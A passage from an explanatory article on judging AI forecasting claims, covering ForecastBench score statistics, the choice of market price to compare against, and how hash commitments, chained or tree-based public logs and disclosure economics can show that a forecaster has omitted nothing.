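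On those 57, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. That lead would disappear if their score averaged 0.03 worse than the market's on the other 33. This could happen if the market was at 50% on all 33 and the superforecasters were three percentage points further from the right answer each time. That may not have happened, but the possibility makes the published lead less certain than it looks.

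### 527 entries against the market

The institute adjusts each market score for difficulty by subtracting the market's own squared error on the same question. If an entry's forecast is 30%, the market's is 20%, and the event doesn't happen, the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. An entry that beats the market on average has a negative adjusted score.

Dominus calculated this for 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. To see how much luck could matter, Dominus drew a random set of questions from each entry's list 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the entry's average each time. After a correction for running 527 tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

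Two came close.

| Entry | Average adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi, version of 10 May 2026 | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

The correction, called Benjamini–Hochberg, aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of all discoveries. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, and the threshold rises with the number of entries that pass. With 527 tests, a single winner needs a p-value below about 0.0001, which neither of these two had. The threshold for 442 losers is much looser, at about 0.04, which is how 442 could pass with the correction when Dominus found 437 without it.

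The method could miss exceptional entries because, with 2,000 random draws, the smallest p-value it could produce was 0.0005. At least six entries would have had to beat the market at that level before any could pass. Dominus mentions this limit for a stricter correction, but it also affects Benjamini–Hochberg. The limit didn't change the verdict here, since Cassi's p-value was well above 0.0005.

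Dominus argues that it is fair to read the two uncorrected p-values anyway, because others had named both entries weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute named Cassi because it had performed best on largely the same questions, so its result still needs correcting for luck. A fair test would use questions that resolved after Cassi was named.

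### Which market price?

The test compared the 442 entries with a later market price than the one they were given, but Dominus says they did worse than the price they were given. The institute shows entrants the market price from the day it builds the question set, ten days before forecasts are due, and scores them against the price on the due date. On 3,175 resolved questions, the earlier price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the later one 0.0767.

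An entry that copied the price it was shown would therefore lose to the market by about 0.008 on average, and with enough questions it could count as significantly worse. Some of the 442 may be such entries, but an entry with live web access could have looked up a newer price.

Dominus does compare entries with the earlier price, using the public leaderboard, which converts scores to a scale called the Brier Index. A perfect forecaster gets 100 and one that always predicts 50% gets 50. Copying the price shown to entrants would score 70.9, and 204 of the 273 entries (75%) scored no higher than that. This count doesn't adjust for luck, but it fits the claim better than the 442 does.

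The institute ran its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Including the price raised the typical score from 51.5 to 68.1, still below the 70.9 for copying the price. A customer who saw only the 68.1 might credit the model's own judgement for a gain that came from the market price.

It is hard to prove from the forecasts that an entry copied market prices. A high-ranking anonymous entry, red-lizard, was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of its forecasts. But about half of the market questions had prices below 5% or above 95%, where independent forecasters would often agree closely, so Dominus claims only that the forecasts resemble the prices.

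### A score that moved while the forecasts stood still

The superforecasters' market score on ForecastBench fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts since July 2024. The fall came from the way the institute converts adjusted scores to the Brier Index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(C + adjusted score))

C, the market's average squared error over all resolved questions, rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved. The superforecasters' adjusted score stayed at −0.0173, but their index fell by almost five points. Cassi overtook them on the leaderboard at the end of June.

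A reader comparing an April press release with an August one could easily conclude that the humans had got worse. Comparing two entries on the same day avoids this, although the gap between them in index points also changes with C. The adjusted score is safer to quote, though it still depends somewhat on the mix of questions, because the average entry trails the market by less when the market is unsure. Dominus estimated that correcting for this would move the superforecasters' result only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

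Dominus could work this out because the institute publishes the forecasts, the scoring code and every past version of the leaderboard. The analysis used 423,396 resolved forecasts and 239 saved versions of the leaderboard. In March the leaderboard file switched from Brier scores, where lower is better, to the index, where higher is better, but kept the same column names. Anyone with only the latest copy would have missed the switch.

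The public files still have gaps. Dominus could match only 106 of the 273 leaderboard entries to forecast files by name. ForecastBench can show that an entry's list of forecasts is complete, but many outside developers enter under invented names such as blue-turtle, so a customer may not be able to tell how many other entries the same developer made.

The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026. These would replace a two-year-old sample of human forecasts on 57 resolved questions, but the slowest of the new market questions will also take years to resolve.

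### Companies that publish their own lists

Some smaller companies say they publish every forecast. See-Market's *AI market-call public hit rate* (2026) offers a downloadable file of all its dated calls on whether a market will rise or fall. See-Market grades each call by comparing the price that day with the closing price five trading days later. This fixed rule makes it hard to move deadlines or void awkward questions.

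As the company describes its grading, the calls don't include probabilities, so a reader can check only the hit rate. Share prices rise in more weeks than they fall, so a system that always predicted a rise would usually be right more than half the time. See-Market also makes no call on some days, and it doesn't grade those days. A reader would need to compare its hit rate with that of always predicting a rise in the same markets on the same days.

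Phronesis says its *Public calibration ledger* lists every forecast the company has ever issued, including those still waiting for an outcome. An outsider could confirm this only with copies of the forecasts from another source. Each forecast gives a range of possible values for a number, such as a figure in a company's quarterly accounts, so the Brier score for yes-or-no questions doesn't apply directly.

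Voidly runs several prediction models, but only one, which forecasts seven days ahead, has a log of daily predictions with outcomes. For the others, it reports results from tests done during training and lists the number of live predictions as zero. This distinction matters because *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses, found that most claims of AI matching the best human forecasters relied on backtests that had not been reliably confirmed on live questions.

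## How can a forecaster prove that nothing was left out?

To prove that nothing was left out, a forecaster needs a public log that nobody can secretly alter and a rule, fixed in advance, for which forecasts go into it. The log is easy to build with standard cryptography, but the rule takes more thought. Without the rule, even a perfect log is little proof that the record is complete.

### What a sealed forecast proves

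In *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Schneier (1996) imagines a stockbroker, Alice, who wants to convince an investor, Bob, that she can pick winning shares. If she tells him her picks now, he can buy the shares without paying her. If she shows him last month's picks, he can't tell whether she changed them after seeing the results.

Alice can solve this with a commitment. She runs her forecast through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 64 characters, and publishes only the string. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string. When Alice later reveals her forecast, Bob hashes it himself and checks that the result matches the string she published.

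Hashing alone does not hide a short forecast. If a forecaster hashes only the text "30%", anyone can hash all 101 whole percentages and see which one matches. The forecaster therefore adds a long random number to the text before hashing it, and reveals both later.

The hash function must also make it impractical to create different documents with the same hash. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) committed to a forecast by publishing its hash from an older function, MD5. They had prepared twelve documents with that hash, each naming a different winner, including one that named Barack Obama. They revealed the trick themselves to persuade people to stop using MD5.

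A commitment also needs outside evidence of its date. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on language models that judge other models' work, reports the result of every prediction its researchers committed to. Only 32 of the 83 parts of those predictions came true. But the researchers kept the commitments in a private repository, and they acknowledge that no third party recorded the dates. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) has better evidence because its researchers used OpenTimestamps, which records hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger they did not control. Of their 76 timestamps, 71 had reached the blockchain.

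A well-made commitment proves the content of a forecast and that it existed by a certain date, but it doesn't show what other forecasts the forecaster made. A forecaster can commit to both "yes" and "no" and reveal only the one that turns out to be correct. In *Predic-tweet*, a proposal on the code-sharing site GitHub, shabda points out that this works because the public forgets the commitments whose contents are never revealed.

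### Turning commitments into a log

To prevent this, the forecaster has to make unopened commitments impossible to forget.

1. Number every entry.
2. Chain the entries together by calculating each one's fingerprint from its own contents and the previous fingerprint. The latest fingerprint then depends on every entry so far.
3. Publish the latest fingerprint and the number of entries on a fixed schedule, such as every Friday at noon.
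4. Let outsiders download and keep copies.
5. Give every entry an opening date when it goes into the log. If the forecaster doesn't open it by then, give it the worst possible Brier score, which is 1.

Under these rules, committing to both answers no longer improves a bot's score. If a bot gives "yes" 90% in one entry and 10% in another, it has to open both, and they score 0.01 and 0.81, an average of 0.41. If it leaves the worse one sealed, that entry scores 1 instead of 0.81.

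The schedule matters because the published fingerprint dates the entries. If a bot enters a forecast on Tuesday about a vote on Thursday, a fingerprint published on Friday can't prove that the forecast was made before the vote. A developer free to publish at any time could wait for a few results and rewrite the latest entries before anyone else had a copy.

*Hard to Fool* (2026) describes a chained ledger for an AI system that does financial research. The ledger records every trial, including crashes, and the research stops if anybody edits, removes or reorders an entry. This protects well against accidents, but the owner of a chain can always recalculate the whole thing, so outsiders need their own copies of earlier fingerprints to detect this.

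### A deletion in a five-entry log

In a simple example, the forecaster computes each entry's fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the entry's number and its percentage, and keeping the last two digits. For the first entry, the previous fingerprint is set to 0.

| Entry | Chance of "yes" | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0 + 1 + 80 = 81 | 81 |
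| 2 | 30% | 567 + 2 + 30 = 599 | 99 |
| 3 | 90% | 693 + 3 + 90 = 786 | 86 |
| 4 | 60% | 602 + 4 + 60 = 666 | 66 |
| 5 | 75% | 462 + 5 + 75 = 542 | 42 |

On Friday the developer publishes "five entries, fingerprint 42", and a subscriber saves it. The event predicted in entry 3 then doesn't happen. The developer deletes that entry and renumbers the last two to leave no gap. The old entry 4 now gives 693 + 3 + 60 = 756, or 56, and the old entry 5 gives 392 + 4 + 75 = 471, or 71. The subscriber recalculates the chain from the four remaining entries, gets 71 instead of 42, and knows somebody has changed the log.

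The subscriber can discover this without a copy of the deleted forecast, entry 3, but would need one to learn its contents.

This fingerprint has only 100 possible values, so it is easy to forge. If the developer also changed the last forecast from 75% to 46%, the chain would end in 42 again, and outsiders could detect the deletion only by counting the entries. A SHA-256 fingerprint has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many for the developer to find a match by trial and error. In a real log, each entry would contain a commitment instead of a visible percentage, so outsiders could check the chain while the forecasts were still secret.

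### Two versions of the same log

Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate in which a company, called a certification authority, vouches that the site is genuine. A wrongly issued certificate could let a criminal impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency is a system of append-only logs of these certificates, whose operators can add entries but can't change or remove them. The bank can watch the logs for certificates it never asked for. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, notes that the same method could log any kind of data.

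These logs use a tree instead of a chain, which makes them quicker to check. The software hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the pairs, until a single hash covers everything. To prove that forecast 3 is in a log of five, the developer supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the hash of entry 5. Anyone with forecast 3 can then recalculate the final hash. For a log of a million entries, this proof needs only about 20 hashes. A similar list of at most 21 hashes proves that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

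The log's operator also returns a signed, dated receipt for each new entry. If a subscriber holds a receipt for a forecast and the operator can't prove that the forecast is in the log, the receipt is evidence against the operator.

However, a dishonest developer could show different logs to different people. Suppose Ann sees all five entries in the example, while Ben sees the four that remain after the deletion. Both logs pass every internal check, and the developer can keep adding to each without contradicting its earlier entries. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't stop this attack and leave the solution to others. Laurie was more optimistic in an earlier draft, because comparing the logs' fingerprints reveals the difference, but this helps only if somebody compares them.

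The Certificate Transparency project therefore describes a "gossip" protocol, in which programs that monitor logs share the data they have received. Ann's program would report 42 and Ben's would report 71. If Ann's and Ben's copies had different lengths, they could ask the operator to prove that the longer copy contained the shorter one. A forecaster can make the comparison easier by also publishing each fingerprint somewhere that looks the same to everyone, such as a newspaper or the Bitcoin blockchain.

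Certificate authorities have a strong reason to use the logs. According to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome blocks websites whose certificates date from after 30 April 2018 and aren't logged, and Apple and Firefox have their own requirements. Nobody enforces a similar rule for forecasts. Customers could partly enforce one themselves by ignoring any successful forecast that a company can't show it logged before the outcome.

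### Forecasts that never enter the log

A log proves that nobody removed an entry, but not that the developer entered every forecast. The developer could forecast 300 questions and log only the easy ones. It could also keep a hundred logs, each under a different name, and advertise the one that did best, which would pass every check.

Readers can check for missing forecasts when someone other than the forecaster sets the list of questions. Forty8, a statistical forecaster for the 2026 World Cup, committed each set of forecasts to a public, append-only history before kick-off. Because FIFA publishes the fixtures, anyone could check whether a match was missing. Forty8 also published hashes of its input data, so an outsider could trace each probability to the data behind it. But it recalculated its forecasts after every matchday, so scoring its forecast of the champion requires a rule for which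 date's forecast counts.

When there is no fixture list, the forecaster can announce a rule such as "every yes-or-no question in this tournament". If the tournament has 300 questions and the log has 281 entries, 19 are missing. The rule must leave no room for judgement about which questions are important.

A question list doesn't rule out second logs, because each of the hundred logs could answer the same 300 questions. The company therefore has to name one log publicly before the first outcome, and customers should ignore any log it names later. A company could still get around this by setting up several businesses, each with its own log, and closing the ones that forecast badly.

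### What the rule must cover for an AI system

An AI developer has to fix more choices in advance than a human forecaster does, because it can easily change the system or run it again. A declaration might look like this.

| Choice | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Questions | Every yes-or-no question in the next Metaculus bot tournament |
| Timing | One forecast per question, within 24 hours of its opening |
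| Version | A named language model, and the hash of one frozen copy of the prompts and software |
| Number of samples | Five runs per question |
| Combination | The median of the runs, or 50% if fewer than three finish |
| Resolution | Metaculus decides every outcome |
| Voids | Only questions that Metaculus annuls |
| Log | One web address, with this declaration as entry 1 |

The rule for combining samples is easy to overlook. A developer who logged all five runs but no rule for combining them could later cite whichever run or average turned out to be right.

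If the developer logs only one number before the outcome, it can't wait for the outcome and then choose the most accurate of several runs. But an employee may have looked at five runs beforehand and logged the most sensible one. That isn't cheating, but the record would then partly measure the employee's judgement, and a customer who bought only the software wouldn't get the same results.

The rule also has to cover crashed runs, since a developer could otherwise explain away a missing forecast as a software failure. If the supplier withdraws the language model, the developer should close the record, leave it online and start a new one.

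The developer can also commit to the scoring software. *Hard to Fool* describes this for studies whose data don't exist yet. Its ledger fixes both the specification and the code that will calculate the verdict, and the system judges each study only once. For forecasts, this would stop a developer from trying several scoring methods and publishing the most flattering result. It wouldn't prevent honest mistakes in the code, but a log does preserve a forecast's first probabilities, whereas World Monitor's software replaced them with later ones.

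In *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks*, Wen and Gui also propose pre-registering tests of AI forecasters and checking for leaked answers. So far they have applied their method only to 24 past events, and they call the scores a stress test that doesn't guarantee anything.

### Protocols and registries in use

*The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) is the most complete example. The group, at ETH Zurich, set out to forecast when asset price bubbles would end. They put each forecast in a document, posted the document's hash in a paper on a public scientific server, and announced when they would publish the document. The server dated each version of the paper and kept the old ones. Every new version repeated the earlier hashes, so the group could not drop one unnoticed.

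The group opened all four forecasts in May 2010. By its own assessment, Brazil's share index and gold had changed course within the forecast dates, a European bond index had changed just before the forecast was made, and the result for cotton was unclear. In the third round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) put 27 assets in a single document with one hash, a simple way to ensure that they could not reveal the successes without the failures.

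Hashing didn't solve three problems with the experiment. The group searched thousands of price series and made a forecast only when it felt confident, so outsiders had no list of forecasts to expect. It said it wasn't running a similar experiment elsewhere, but gave readers no way to check. It also hadn't defined success in advance, and when it opened the third document, it graded the results with what it called a "somewhat subjective" score. It gave the lowest grade to three of its 25 forecasts of when a bubble would end, so the grading wasn't simply self-serving, but a strict outsider might have failed more.

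Other designs try to guarantee that forecasts get opened. In *Sealed predictions a solution*, George describes a web application that automatically publishes each prediction on a date its author chose and doesn't let authors delete anything. George can read the sealed predictions early, so users have to trust him. In shabda's proposal, the forecaster, a notary and an automatic key publisher each hold a key, and any two keys open the forecast. Once the key publisher releases its key on schedule, the notary can open the forecast without the forecaster's help. The forecast can still stay secret if the notary sides with the forecaster. The implementation section on shabda's page is empty.

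de Vries (2026), in *Track Record*, runs a public registry of his own forecasts. He promises to fix each probability and deadline when he posts it and never to delete a failure. In late April the registry had nine forecasts and no outcomes. He chose all nine questions, and two of them show why that matters. One gives a 50% chance that the registry will have at least ten forecasts a year later, which he can decide himself. Another gives a 65% chance that OpenAI will launch GPT-5 or a successor by the end of 2026, although OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in August 2025. An unalterable log would preserve both forecasts perfectly, but neither is evidence of skill.

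### When silence is evidence

Economists have asked whether forecasters need these methods, since customers could assume the worst about whatever a forecaster doesn't publish. Suppose five forecasters have Brier scores of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, where lower is better. Each can prove its score or stay silent, but can't lie. If all five stayed silent, customers would expect the average, 0.20, from each, so the two best forecasters gain by publishing. The other three average 0.25, so the one with 0.20 now gains by publishing too. The last two average 0.275, so the one with 0.25 also publishes. Only the worst forecaster is still silent, and customers can infer its score.

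In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version of this result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes it is bad, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything that matters.

The same reasoning works for individual forecasts. The calibrated forecaster who made 100 forecasts at 70% and hid half of its misses published 70 hits and 15 misses. A customer who knows that it made 100 can count the missing 15 as misses and calculate the correct hit rate of 70%, so the forecaster gains nothing by hiding them.

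Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the best ones, and the buyer concludes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a company says how many calls it made and lists ten "notable calls" on a web page, a customer can likewise conclude that the others were no better than the worst of the ten.

Milgrom points out that all this depends on the buyer being able to verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that wouldn't hurt the business to release. His explanation is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has anything to disclose.

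Suppose half of all forecasters are new and have no record, and customers expect them to score 0.20 on average. The other half are split equally among the five scores above. If the forecasters with 0.25 and 0.30 stay silent, the average score among everyone who is silent is

(0.5 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.30)/0.7 = 0.221.

That is better than 0.25, so both forecasters gain by staying silent and passing for newcomers. A cautious customer who assumed that every silent forecaster was as bad as the worst one would be unfair to most of them.

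*Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, finds that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to learn whether the firm has information. In the example, a customer who discovers that a silent forecaster has a record would expect its score to be 0.275. If the chance of discovery is above about 53%, the forecaster with a score of 0.25 does better by publishing. So even an imperfect outside count can make a company more open.

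AI developers can hide results more easily than Dye's managers can. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models someone who holds an unknown amount of data and can drop observations until the rest imitate any pattern. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the sender can keep running experiments and disclose only the results it likes, while the receiver never learns how many it ran. A developer who can rerun its bot in private is in much the same position. A log and a question list restore the condition Milgrom's argument needs, because customers can use them to see how many forecasts to expect.

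### Secrecy, side effects and cost

Delaying the release of forecasts largely resolves companies' reasonable concern that customers won't pay for forecasts anyone can read. Paying customers see each forecast immediately, while the public sees only a hash until the event is over, when the forecast has lost most of its commercial value. The timing and number of entries can still reveal something, for instance if a company logs fifty forecasts on the day before a central bank meets. Logging on a fixed timetable reduces this risk.

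Publishing a forecast can also affect the event. A prediction that a bank will fail could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. Sornette and colleagues gave "liability, ethics and speculation" as reasons for keeping their forecasts secret until the end. Delaying publication works well here too, but some forecasts remain sensitive after the event. *Is there a convenient way to make sealed predictions*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, mentions people who believe they know how to build human-level AI and consider their ideas too dangerous to publish. A client's questions about its own merger plans could stay confidential for years.

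Keeping the log takes very little work, since publishing a fingerprint means posting 64 characters a week. Answering the declared questions takes more. FutureSearch's forecast about colds cost $8, and at that rate 300 questions would cost $2,400, or more if each needed several runs. Resolving them at 13 minutes each would take 65 hours, unless the developer used a tournament whose organiser does that work. This is manageable for a company that sells forecasts but could be too much for a hobbyist, who could declare a shorter list.

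If forecasts have to stay secret, a company can hire a confidential auditor. The auditor receives the full text of every entry, checks it against the public hashes, and publishes the score and the number of forecasts. The company can't leave entries out, because the hashes and the entry count are already public. Customers still have to trust the auditor to judge the outcomes fairly, and an auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. Delayed release is better when possible, because anyone can check the results.

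An auditor can, however, look for forecasts that never entered the log by comparing the number of logged runs with the company's bills, because language model suppliers charge for every run. At $8 each, 5,000 unlogged forecasts would add $40,000 to the bills. The auditor could ask the company to explain the difference, though ordinary testing would account for some of it. A company that ran models on its own computers would have usage logs instead of bills, and it could alter those logs more easily.
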